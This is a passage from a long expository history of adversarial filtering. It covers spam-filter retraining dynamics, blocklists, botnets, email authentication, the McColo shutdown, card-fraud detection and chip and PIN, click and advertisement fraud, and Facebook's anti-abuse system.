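| In the long run | 0.67 | swings ever wider | 0.37 |

With b at −0.5, each round halves the distance to the stable point, and the weight settles at 0.67. With b at −1.2, the distance grows by a fifth each round. Retraining gives the phrase too much weight, spammers drop it, and the next retraining gives it too little.

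The last column adds a penalty for large weights, which divides each round's result by 1 plus the penalty. Engineers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. Here the penalty makes the filter react less to each round of data. The distance now shrinks by a fifth each time, and the weight settles at 0.37. In general, retraining settles if the absolute value of b is less than 1 plus the penalty.

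The penalty makes the filter less accurate. At a weight of 0.37, the data would justify 1 − 1.2 × 0.37, or about 0.56, so the filter permanently underrates the phrase. Without the penalty, the stable point is 0.45, where the weight matches the data. Hardt shows that engineers could calculate this point after two rounds of retraining. In the last column, the weight first rises by 0.67 and then falls by 0.53, a ratio of −0.8. Multiplying by 1.5 to undo the penalty gives b = −1.2, from which the stable point follows. But if they then went back to retraining without the penalty, any small error in the weight would grow by a fifth each round.

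A stable model can also be a bad one. If b were −9, the stable weight without a penalty would be 0.1. That weight would match the data exactly, but only because spammers had nearly stopped using the phrase and it had lost nine-tenths of its value as evidence. If spammers could do the same with every feature, the filter would be stable and catch very little. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model is close to the best possible one if the data respond weakly enough to the model. But even the best possible filter may let through a lot of spam, as it does in the example of the hijacked computers.

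Hardt proves a stronger result for models that influence their data heavily. If engineers rescale the model to a fixed size after each round, retraining recovers the direction of the underlying signal however large b is. This is useful for ranking videos, where only the order matters. But the proof assumes that b is not negative, so the result does not cover evaders.

Hardt also lets s and b change over time. If they eventually settle and b stays within the limit, the model settles too. If they vary with no pattern, the model may have no stable point to reach. If they repeat, as seasonal spam does, the model ends up in a repeating cycle.

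Suppose b is −0.5, there is no penalty, and s alternates between 1 and 0.5. Starting from 0, retraining produces weights of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Each weight fits the round that just ended but is off by 1 in the next. Training on two rounds at a time would bring the weight to 0.5 and keep it there, but it would still be off by 0.25 in every round.

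## 2003 to 2026: raising the spammer's costs

In the equilibrium models, a filter's error falls when evasion becomes more expensive, even if the filter stays the same. From about 2003, mail providers, researchers and card companies tried to make spamming more expensive by methods that did not require retraining filters on each new batch of messages. They targeted the machines that sent spam, the sender names that spammers forged and the bank accounts that received the revenue.

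### Blocking machines instead of messages

A spammer can easily reword a message, but the machine that delivers it must reveal its internet address to connect. Mail servers can therefore use sender reputation, a record of how much mail an address has sent, how many recipients complained, and how often it sent mail to bait accounts. Like a content filter, reputation needs fresh reports, but a spammer can't repair it by rewording the message.

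Many blocklists updated only once an hour, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update. Others used botnets, networks of hijacked computers. Specialists infected the machines and rented them out, in one case for $3 per computer per month. By June 2006, according to IronPort, 80% of spam came from hijacked machines.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how quickly bots in the Storm botnet appeared on one blocklist. Of the 40,864 bots that reported on their deliveries, 81% were listed at some point. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the rest were listed within an hour and a half.

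The Storm botnet kept sending spam despite blocklists, because a blocklist protects only the servers that consult it and new bots were cheap. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues put the price of infecting a thousand computers at about $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia in *Click Trajectories* (2011).

Blocking limited how much spam each machine could send. The Mega-D botnet once sent 40% of all spam from relatively few computers. An analyst quoted in InternetNews' *Report Says Spam Arms Race Escalating* thought this could not last, because providers would block addresses that sent so much.

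Some blocklists include addresses without any evidence that they have sent spam. The Policy Blocklist, run by the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, covers addresses that should not deliver mail directly to other providers, such as those of home broadband customers. A newly infected home computer's address may therefore be on the list before the computer sends its first message. Spammers can get around this by sending from webmail accounts, which benefit from the good reputation of the company that runs them.

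### Proving who sent a message

An IP address's reputation passes to whoever uses the address next. It would be better to attach reputation to a domain name, such as a bank's, but email's original design lets senders claim any name. Each message has two sender addresses, and a spammer can forge both. The envelope address tells mail servers where to return undeliverable mail, and the From address is the one the reader sees.

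SPF (Sender Policy Framework), first proposed in 2003, lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. When a message arrives, the receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on the list for the domain in the envelope address. SPF ignores the From address. It often fails when someone forwards a message, because the forwarding server is not on the original domain's list.

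DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to a message. The sending server computes a fingerprint of the body and some of the headers, and signs it with a private key. The receiver fetches the matching public key from the domain name system and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the signing domain took responsibility for the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. Forwarding usually leaves those parts unchanged, so the signature stays valid. But the signing domain can differ from the one in the From address. A spammer who gets a reputable service to sign one message can also resend that message to millions of people with the signature intact.

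Under DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), published in 2012, a message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From address the reader sees. The owner of the From domain publishes a policy asking receivers to deliver failing messages as usual, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

Suppose a fraudster who owns the domain pills.example sends a message that appears to come from mybank.example. If the records for pills.example are correct, the message passes SPF and DKIM but fails DMARC, because neither check succeeded for the bank's domain. If the fraudster instead registers mybank-help.example and sends from there, the message passes all three.

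Spammers quickly learned to authenticate domains of their own. Microsoft's Sender ID, a relative of SPF, came out in 2004, and at first spammers used it more than legitimate senders did. By about 2007, almost 40% of legitimate mail complied with it.

These checks let a filter keep a good or bad record for each domain, because other senders cannot easily forge it. Passing them is not evidence that a message is wanted. A spammer could buy new domains in bulk for under a dollar each, but a new domain has no good record, so a filter can treat it with suspicion.

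Authentication comes closer to convergence against exact domain forgery than any filter described so far. If a domain's owner asks receivers to reject mail that fails the check, and they comply, it stops future forgeries as well as current ones without new labelled examples. The remaining work is mostly administration, such as updating server lists and replacing old keys. But like the chip in a payment card, authentication stops only one kind of forgery, and criminals can still try others.

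### What a million messages earned

The extra cost a spammer can bear depends on what the messages earn. Kanich and colleagues measured this by infiltrating Storm, a botnet whose operators sent instructions to their bots through intermediate machines. The researchers ran eight of these machines and changed the links in spam that the bots were already going to send. People who clicked reached a copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. Anyone who tried to check out saw an error page, and the researchers counted the attempt as a sale.

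The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in spring 2008:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages that bots were told to send | 347,590,389 |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

That is one sale per 12.4 million messages. The 28 orders were worth $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages. If the pharmacy kept half, as was common, the spammer would have earned just under $4 per million. Hiring someone else to send the messages cost almost $80 per million, about 20 times those earnings. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were running the campaign themselves, since they could send mail for little more than the cost of maintaining the botnet.

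Kanich and colleagues saw only about 1.5% of Storm's activity, so they scaled up their results to estimate that the whole campaign earned roughly $7,000 a day before costs. The estimate is rough because there were so few sales that chance alone could easily have moved the count by ten in either direction. They also warned against applying their rate to other spam.

Graham had predicted that spam would stop being profitable once nearly everyone had a good filter. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail put about one in 14,600 of the pharmacy messages in the inbox, and Hotmail put none there. If every recipient had used Gmail's filter, about 24,000 messages would have reached inboxes, and more than four in ten of those messages would have had to produce a click to account for the 10,522 visits. Unless many people were clicking links in their spam folders, most visitors probably had weaker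 filters. Kanich and colleagues found many small domains that seemed to have no effective protection.

### Disconnecting McColo

Botnets were vulnerable because they relied on control servers. McColo, a Californian company, hosted these servers for several large botnets, including Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock, according to eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*. On 11 November 2008, after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation, McColo's two internet providers cut it off. The computers in the botnets were still infected, but they had lost contact with their operators.

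Spam fell immediately. Google's *2008* (2009) reported a 70% drop across the business mail Google filtered, and Spamhaus saw a drop of about 60%. Other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures came from organisations that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it.

In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) found evidence at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers that the shutdown had removed much of the spam that was easiest to catch. Mail rejected by sender blocklists fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. A check that rejected mail to nonexistent accounts had stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days before the shutdown, but stopped only about 50,000 a day afterwards.

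Spam returned to its old level by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the McColo shutdown (Google, 2009). Google said spam had grown by an average of 1.2% a day that quarter (quoted in Hines, 2009), a rate that doubles it in about two months. The company suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets to survive another shutdown. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam had fallen in 87% of the regions that sent it, but the number of known spam sources kept rising.

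Later shutdowns achieved less. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reported that spam recovered in under a month after the host 3FN was shut down, and in two days after another host, Real Host, was shut down. Defenders then targeted botnets directly. After they took down Mega-D in November 2009, *FireEye's Ozdok Botnet Takedown In Spam Blocklists and Volume* (Quarterman) reported only a slight dip in the number of blocklisted addresses on one network, which was already falling.

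Four months is much longer than the week it had taken spammers to adapt to some new filtering techniques at Hotmail. The shorter recoveries suggest that spammers had learned to keep backups, but the later targets may also have mattered less.

### Closing the bank accounts

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the business that would be hardest for spammers to replace. From August to October 2010, they collected almost a billion links from spam and visited the advertised sites. They then bought medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and traced each payment to the bank that received it.

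| What the seller needs | How concentrated it was | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar handled almost 40% of advertised domains | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | One provider hosted over 10% of the web servers | From about $30 a month |
| Bank account for card payments | Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods | Setup fees and days or weeks of checks |

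The sellers also had little room for higher costs. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, broke down one seller's finances and found that costs took up 83.6% of revenue, leaving a profit of 16.3%. If costs had risen by about a fifth, the seller would have made no profit.

Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse card payments to the sellers' banks. In practice, the owners of copied brands took the lead. They bought something from a site, used the card record to identify the seller's bank, and complained to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. Savage told Krebs on Security that this process doesn't require a judge.

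McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 groups of online pharmacies and software sellers for two years, placing 429 successful orders. After a complaint, the seller almost always stopped using the account within 30 days. The table compares those accounts with others that fell out of use without a known complaint:

| Next order from the same seller | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) | Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | Pharmacy, complaint (32) |
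|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 41% | 13% | 35% | 9% |
| Different bank | 41% | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| No successful order | 18% | 38% | 18% | 13% |

Complaints drove sellers away from their banks. Banks held back part of the revenue to cover refunds, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit over $1 million. But the pharmacies usually found another bank.

The software sellers did worse. The numbers in the table are small, but people on the sellers' own forums also wrote that the business was collapsing. One large software company had complained about every seller and pursued each new account the sellers opened. Two sellers kept their banks by dropping that company's products and continuing to sell pirated copies of other companies' software.

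Pharmacies began to disguise their payments. In 2010, almost 90% of their transactions carried the correct code for medicines. By the last two months of the study, close to 70% carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries.

The sellers also tried to identify investigators before accepting an order, by phoning new customers or asking for identity documents. This screening was itself a filter, and it produced false positives. One person who advertised for a pharmacy complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. According to McCoy (2016), the companies processing these payments were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers by 2016.

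The payment campaign thus also became an arms race, but sellers lost customers when they evaded it. McCoy and colleagues did not measure whether the campaign reduced the amount of spam.

### Spam's share of email

Spam has become a smaller part of email since the late 2000s. The table combines several sources, including Kaspersky figures that Bisson (2018) reported:

| Year | Spam as a share of email | Source |
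|---|---|---|
| 1998 | about 10% | early estimate |
| 2004 | 77% | MX Logic |
| 2005 | 68% | MX Logic |
| 2008, second half | 97% | Microsoft |
| 2009 | 85% | Kaspersky |
| 2016 | 58% | Kaspersky, in Bisson |
| 2017 | 56% | Kaspersky, in Bisson |
| 2023 | 46% | Kaspersky |
| 2025 | 45% | Kaspersky |

The rows are not all comparable. Each company measures mail to its own customers, and the share of spam it finds depends on whether it counts messages before or after blocklists reject some of them. Microsoft included messages that its servers refused. If 97 of every 100 messages are spam and blocklists reject 80 of those 97, a company that counts only the remaining 20 will find that 17, or 85%, are spam. The difference between the 2008 and 2009 figures therefore does not necessarily mean that spam declined.

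Kaspersky's own figures make a better series. In them, spam's share of email fell from 85% to 45%, or from almost six spam messages per legitimate one to about 0.8. A filter with unchanged error rates would therefore leave about a seventh as much spam in the inbox relative to legitimate mail. But the share also falls when people send more legitimate mail, and the figures do not show how much of the drop came from filters, shutdowns and payment pressure and how much from spammers moving to other channels, such as social media.

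### Rules for bulk senders

The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 banned false headers and required a way to unsubscribe, but it let companies send advertising without asking permission. It led to some convictions but had little effect on the volume of spam, because many spammers were abroad or hard to trace and much of what they did was already illegal.

Large mail providers had more leverage because they could refuse the mail. From February 2024, Google required anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy and make the From address match an authenticated domain. Marketing messages also needed a one-click way to unsubscribe, and senders had to keep spam reports below 0.3% of delivered messages. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time. In May 2025, Microsoft began requiring SPF, DKIM and DMARC from domains that sent over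 5,000 messages a day to its consumer mail services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. In November 2025, Google tightened enforcement by temporarily or permanently rejecting more of the mail that broke its rules.

Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of 265 billion. The drop shows that the rules changed what senders did, and having less unauthenticated mail makes forgeries easier to spot. But it doesn't measure how much spam disappeared, because legitimate companies that fix their records and spammers who authenticate new domains can both contribute to it. A sender can also satisfy Google's rule with a DMARC policy that asks receivers to take no action against forgeries. Kaspersky's estimate of spam's share of email barely changed between 2023, before the rules, and 2025.

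## 1992 to 2026: payment, click and advertising fraud

Card fraud is easier to measure than the harm done by spam, because each fraud that gets past a bank costs a known sum. British records of those sums go back to the early 1990s. They also show where fraud moved after the industry blocked particular methods, first with chip cards and later with passcodes for online purchases.

### How a bank scores a payment

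Ghosh and Reilly described a neural network for detecting card fraud in 1994, four years before Sahami and colleagues published their spam filter. A neural network passes features through layers of weighted sums, so it can learn that a combination is suspicious even when each part is ordinary. A cardholder may often spend €300, often shop abroad and often buy things at night, but never do all three at once. Naive Bayes would miss this unusual combination because it treats each feature as separate evidence. Random forests, which average the scores of many decision trees, gave the best results in several later comparisons.

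The classifier is only one part of the system. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe five layers of checks, modelled on those of the company that supplied their data:

1. The terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is blocked.
2. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand, refuse payments that are clearly suspicious.
3. Scoring rules, also written by hand, compare the payment with the cardholder's history. One might give a score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another on a different continent.
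4. The trained classifier estimates the probability of fraud.
5. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments.

The first two layers have to accept or reject a payment while the customer waits, so they use little information. The other three layers examine accepted payments after they go through. When investigators confirm a fraud, they block the card immediately, which prevents further fraud on it.

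Many of the classifier's features describe the cardholder's habits, such as average spending, the number of payments that day and the location of recent purchases. A thief who buys a stolen card number usually doesn't know these habits, so they are harder to imitate than the wording of a legitimate email.

### Late and biased labels

Investigators can check only a few payments. In the experiments by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, they checked 100 cards a day. The remaining labels depend on cardholders noticing a fraud and disputing it. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the company assumes it was genuine. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that fraud labels usually arrive after 30 to 180 days. A thief with a new method may therefore have weeks before the classifier can learn from most examples of it.

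The labels are also biased. A fraud that the cardholder overlooks goes into the training data as a genuine payment. Investigators' quick labels cover only payments that the current system flags, so a new kind of fraud that scores low may not get any of these labels. A refused payment never appears on a statement, so nobody can dispute it, and the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent. A blocking rule that refuses many genuine payments can therefore look harmless in the records.

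Checking a random sample of payments would reduce the bias. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because every check on a probably genuine payment would leave a riskier one unchecked.

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) reports that classifiers trained on labels often do better in practice than systems that flag any payment unusual for the cardholder, which need no labels. This is especially true for attacks that were already under way during training.

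### Separating quick labels from late ones

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) tested a way to make better use of the quick labels that investigators provide. Their data covered 21.8 million payments by European cardholders from September 2013 to January 2014 and 7.6 million from later in 2014. About 0.2% were fraudulent. The researchers assumed that investigators checked the 100 most suspicious payments each day and that all other labels arrived after a week.

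On any given day, the system could learn from 700 quick labels and about 2.5 million late ones, covering the 16 days before that. The usual approach puts them all in one training set, where the quick labels have little influence. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one random forest on the quick labels and another on the late ones, then averaged the two probabilities. The table shows what share of the daily alerts turned out to be fraud:

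| Training data | 2013–14 payments | 2014 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Quick and late labels together | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Quick labels only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Two separate forests, averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

Separating the labels gave investigators 10 to 13 more real frauds in every 100 alerts, with no extra labelling. The forest trained on 700 quick labels beat the one trained on millions of late ones, because its examples were more recent and resembled the payments investigators would judge next. In the 2017 experiments, however, such a forest was much worse than the others at ranking payments in general.

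Most fraud went undetected at this stage. The first data set contained about 304 frauds a day, so 70 correct alerts meant a recall of 23%, and even 100 correct alerts would have caught only about a third.

The later study covered more than 75 million payments over three years. To test for drift, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared a classifier they never updated with one they retrained every day for ten months. The two performed differently, which indicated that payments had changed. The researchers also created sudden changes by joining payments from two separate months. After the change, the share of alerted cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% for the classifier trained only on late labels and by 7.7% for the combined classifier.

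Changes in cardholders' spending also caused some of the drift. In the 2013 data, alerts became less accurate in December, when cardholders were shopping for Christmas. In February 2015 the alerts of every classifier became more accurate because more cards than usual had been hit by fraud, so a bank that watched only the accuracy of its alerts could mistake a rise in fraud for an improvement in its filter.

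Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried a standard correction for biased samples, which gives extra weight to examples that were unlikely to be selected. The correction made the alerts less accurate. Investigators select the payments that look most like fraud, so it reduced the weight of those payments.

These experiments used past payments, so thieves could not respond to the new classifier. They show that handling labels better can reduce the damage from delay, but they don't show how long the gain would last.

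### Losses per pound spent

The United Kingdom has an unusually long series, with gaps, of card fraud losses as a share of spending. It begins with Levi and Handley (1998), who studied the fall in card fraud during the 1990s. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* gives the industry's figures for 2004 and 2008. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, covers the last decade.

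| Year | Fraud per £100 spent on cards | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 38p | Levi and Handley |
| 2004 | 14p | The Global Treasurer |
| 2008 | 12p | The Global Treasurer |
| 2016 | 8.4p | UK Finance |
| 2021 | 6.3p | UK Finance |
| 2023 | 5.8p | UK Finance |
| 2025 | 5.7p | UK Finance |

The first figure covers only sales of goods, so it may not be fully comparable with the rest. UK Finance's ratios before 2021 also seem to be offset by a year from its loss figures, but this matters little over a decade.

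Card fraud per pound spent has fallen by about 85% since the early 1990s. Much of the fall since 2008 came from growth in spending. Losses were £610 million in 2008 and £595 million in 2025, but dividing each figure by that year's fraud per pound spent suggests that card spending roughly doubled, from about £510 billion to £1,040 billion.

The decline was also uneven. According to Levi and Handley (2002), losses fell from about £165 million at the start of the 1990s to £83 million in 1995, after a report commissioned by the Home Office led to new measures. By 2000 they were approaching £300 million. They fell again after 2008, and Action Fraud, the national reporting centre, put them at £341 million in 2011. Even if spending had not grown since 2008, that would be only 6.7p per £100, so the ratio must have risen again before 2016. Finextra's *UK card fraud losses rise as crooks go back to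 basics* (2013) attributes the first year of this rise to simple methods, such as watching people enter their PINs at cash machines.

### Chip cards and where the fraud went

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data at every payment, so a good copy works as well as the original. A chip uses a stored secret key to compute a new code for each payment, so a recorded code is useless for the next one. British banks combined the chip with a PIN to replace the signature. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS* (2006) reports that the system began on 1 January 2005 and became compulsory in shops equipped for it on 14 February 2006.

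Fraud began to shift to remote purchases almost as soon as the UK introduced chip and PIN. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) compares losses in the first half of 2005 with those in the first half of 2004. Losses from internet, telephone and mail-order purchases, which don't use the chip, rose by 29%, from £70.2 million to £90.6 million. All other card losses fell by 29%, from £182.4 million to £128.8 million. The increase in remote fraud equalled 38% of the fall in other losses, although some of it would probably have happened anyway as more people shopped online.

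Counterfeiters also got around the chip by copying the magnetic stripes that British cards still had and using the copies in countries without chip readers. According to *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, counterfeit fraud dipped in 2005 and 2006 but rose to a peak of £169.8 million in 2008. It fell to £42.1 million in 2012 as more countries adopted chips, and UK Finance puts it at £4.7 million in 2025, 97% below the peak.

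For this one kind of fraud, the result looks much like convergence. Losses have stayed low since 2021, and the chip needs no labelled examples of new counterfeits. But introducing the chip cost £1 billion to £2 billion, and reducing losses to that level took more than a decade and the cooperation of other countries. Meanwhile, the share of card losses from remote purchases grew from 28% in early 2004 to 54% in 2008 and 71% in 2025.

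### Passcodes and persuasion

The next big change, strong customer authentication, targeted remote purchases. It requires two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. The European Union has required it since 2020, with exceptions for some payments, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025). Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* credits the introduction of strong customer authentication over the previous two years with reducing British card fraud.

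British losses from remote purchase fraud fell from £452.6 million in 2020 to £360.5 million in 2023, then rose to £423.5 million in 2025. The number of cases rose by half between 2023 and 2025, to a record 3.2 million. UK Finance explains that criminals talk people into revealing their passcodes, then use them to make a single purchase or add the stolen card to a digital wallet.

The checks still make fraud less profitable. The average loss per remote-purchase case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, so criminals have to deceive more than twice as many cardholders to steal the same amount.

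The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, gives a shorter series for the European Economic Area. Between 2022 and 2024, card fraud ranged from 2.6 to 3.4 cents per €100 spent, with no clear trend. The rate was about 17 times higher than on domestic payments when the other party was outside the area, where strong authentication may not apply. This is evidence that authentication helps, but purchases from distant sellers may also be riskier for other reasons.

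Bank transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than transfers without it, probably because banks ask for it mainly when a transfer is large or risky. A simple comparison of the two rates can make authentication look harmful.

Fraudulent bank transfers in the area reached €2.5 billion in 2024, up 24% in a year and nearly twice the total for card fraud. Criminals manipulated the payer in over half of this transfer fraud by value. The EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, but that manipulation needs other remedies.

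British figures show a similar shift. Between 2020 and 2025, losses from payments that customers did not authorize fell from £783.8 million to £703.4 million, while losses from payments that criminals tricked customers into making rose from £420.7 million to £576.4 million. Total losses grew by 6%. The figures can't show whether the same criminals changed methods.

This kind of payment is hard to filter because the real customer makes it, often on their usual device and with the correct passcode. The first payments may be small enough to look normal. Romance scams, in which the victim sends money to a supposed partner, averaged 9.7 payments per case in 2025. The victim may take months or years to realize what has happened, so these payments are labeled as fraud even later than those made with stolen cards.

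Fraud within this category also shifted away from redirected payments, which banks can sometimes catch by checking whether the name on the receiving account matches the one the customer entered. Redirection scams fell from over half of the category's losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Losses rose by 35% in 2025 alone from scams in which customers paid the person they meant to pay, but that person had lied about an investment, a product or a relationship. Many of these scams start with advertisements on social platforms.

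### Reading the loss series

Chip cards sharply reduced counterfeit fraud. Strong authentication may have caused a smaller drop in remote-purchase fraud, but cases and losses were rising again within a few years. Across all card fraud, defenders seem to have kept pace and made some gains. Fraud per pound spent has declined slowly since 2021, while investigators have kept writing rules and banks have kept retraining classifiers.

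The series can't establish convergence because it doesn't measure that work. It also combines the effects of classifiers, chips, passcodes and changes in how people shop. If customers make more small, low-risk payments, fraud per pound spent can fall even if the filter stays the same.

UK Finance's estimate of prevented fraud gives a rough idea of recall. Banks stopped 61% of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69% in 2025. But the estimate counts payments that banks refused, and banks don't always learn whether those payments were fraudulent. If some were genuine, a bank that became too strict would appear to be preventing more fraud.

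### Clicks that nobody can dispute

Advertisers on search engines usually pay for each click. A website that displays the advertisements gets part of the money, so its owner can profit by having a program click on them. The advertising company uses a filter to decide which clicks to charge for. Labels are even scarcer than for card fraud, because advertisers can't spot a fake click on a bill the way cardholders can spot an unfamiliar purchase on a statement.

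A program that imitates real visitors well enough to pass the filter may never be discovered. The company running the filter also earns money from the clicks it bills, so its own figures for the quality of those clicks would be weak evidence that the filter works.

Retraining can also make filters, including click filters, miss attacks they used to catch. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, SpamAssassin's newest release missed the oldest spam. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, payment fraudsters occasionally retry old methods to see whether the system still catches them. A company can guard against such lapses by testing each new model on old attacks before deploying it.

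### Google's advertisement filter

Advertising companies also have to filter the advertisements themselves. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes the system Google used to block advertisements for counterfeit goods, malicious software, phishing sites and similar abuses. Google wanted to block very few legitimate advertisements and allow very few abusive ones, which a single threshold could not achieve. The system therefore decided automatically only when its confidence was high, and could send uncertain cases to trained experts.

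The automatic part often used a broad classifier to clear obviously harmless advertisements, then narrower ones to look for particular kinds of abuse among the rest. The experts could also write rules, which accounted for less than 4% of the system's impact but let them respond to a new attack within minutes of its discovery. The system monitored each rule and removed it when it stopped working.

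Google's system sorted advertisements into groups by score and sent experts some from every group, whereas the bank investigators had looked only at the most suspicious cases. Reviewing less suspicious advertisements takes some expert time, but it makes it possible to estimate how much abuse the classifiers miss.

Suppose 1,000 advertisements have high scores and 1,000,000 have low ones. Experts check 100 from the first group and find 60 bad ones, then check 1,000 from the second and find one. Scaling up gives estimates of 600 bad advertisements in the first group and 1,000 in the second. Most of the abuse would be among the advertisements that looked safe, though an estimate based on a single find is very uncertain. Google's actual method also favoured widely seen advertisements. Sculley and colleagues report that their sampling made the experts' work 50% more effective than drawing a separate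 sample for each purpose.

Google also checked the labels independently. Senior experts relabelled a sample of the ordinary experts' cases, and a separate group of senior experts checked the results. Google then compared the experts' opinions with those of ordinary users in large surveys and found strong agreement. Without such checks, a mistake the experts shared would affect both the training data and the test, so the filter's measured error would not reveal it.

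Sculley and colleagues rescaled their graphs of the filter's accuracy to protect sensitive data. Outsiders can see that some methods worked better than others, but not how much abuse got through or whether that amount was falling.

Google reported blocking or removing 5.5 billion advertisements in 2023 and 5.1 billion in 2024. The decrease could mean that the filter missed more bad advertisements or that advertisers submitted fewer. Google could also have prevented more submissions by suspending accounts. It suspended 39.2 million advertiser accounts in 2024, up from 12.7 million the year before.

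A larger count of blocked advertisements would be just as hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how many bad ones got through. Blocking 5.1 billion bad advertisements is a recall of 99% if advertisers submitted 5.15 billion bad ones, but 50% if they submitted 10.2 billion. The count may also include legitimate advertisements that Google blocked by mistake. A better measure would be the percentage of advertisements shown to people that broke the rules, which experts could estimate from the kind of sample that Sculley and colleagues describe.

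## 2011 to 2026: social platforms and content moderation

Social platforms now publish estimates of this kind for posts and accounts. Before they did, the most detailed account of their filters was *Facebook Immune System* (2011), by the Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla. It described classifiers that checked everything users did on the site, about 25 billion actions a day. Abuse could spread faster on Facebook than by email. A phisher who stole one user's password could write to all that user's friends, who were likely to trust the message, and then use the accounts of those who fell for it.

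### Four phases of an attack

Stein and colleagues divide the contest into four phases. The attacker controls the first two and the defender controls the last two.

| Phase | What is happening | Who controls it | What Facebook tried to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Abuse is spreading and Facebook has not noticed | Attacker | Shorten it with user reports and searches for unusual activity |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed and is preparing a response | Attacker | Shorten it by building and loading new models quickly |
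| Defense | The response works and the attacker has not noticed | Facebook | Lengthen it by hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around | Facebook | Lengthen it by using features that are expensive to change |

The cycle can repeat indefinitely. Facebook aimed to make each round less profitable until the attacker gave up. One way to hide a response was to keep the phishing messages visible in the suspected phisher's sending account but hide them from everyone else. An attacker who checked only that account would think the attack was still working.

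One phishing attack described in the paper began with a few accounts and grew exponentially as victims gave away their passwords. The system detected it in the eighth hour, then blocked the messages and started returning the accounts to their owners.

When an attack grows like this, a quick response can be better than an accurate one. Stein and colleagues prefer a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If the rates apply to the users affected, today's filter makes 20 mistakes and tomorrow's makes 1,000. Waiting halves the error rate, so it leads to more mistakes if the attack more than doubles during the delay. Waiting also exposes another 99,000 people to the attack, and engineers who spend the day refining one classifier are not working on other attacks.

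Facebook therefore built its system so that engineers could add features and models without restarting it. Some features, such as the number of times users had posted a link in the past hour, updated within 15 milliseconds. Others, such as the number of different people who had posted it, needed a day's worth of data.

Chain letters sometimes grew to 1% to 5% of all communication on the site within minutes, but software that looked for nearly identical text worked well against them. The people who passed them on believed them and were not trying to evade detection.

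### Features that are expensive to change

Engineers usually choose features by how much they improve accuracy, but Stein and colleagues also considered how hard the features would be for an attacker to change. In a talk the same year, *Protecting the Graph*, Stein (2011) pointed out that attackers can get new web addresses easily and change text even more easily.

Phishers on Facebook at first sent messages with predictable subject lines, which were easy to filter. They then broke up the text with punctuation, HTML tags and images, as email spammers had. Facebook responded by filtering on internet addresses and users' spam reports. The phishers now needed botnets or networks of proxy computers, which cost more than new wording, and this attack died out. Other attackers paid for botnets and proxies and used them to log in to stolen accounts without arousing suspicion. Malicious software on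 the victim's own computer used the victim's usual address, so the address gave no reason for suspicion.

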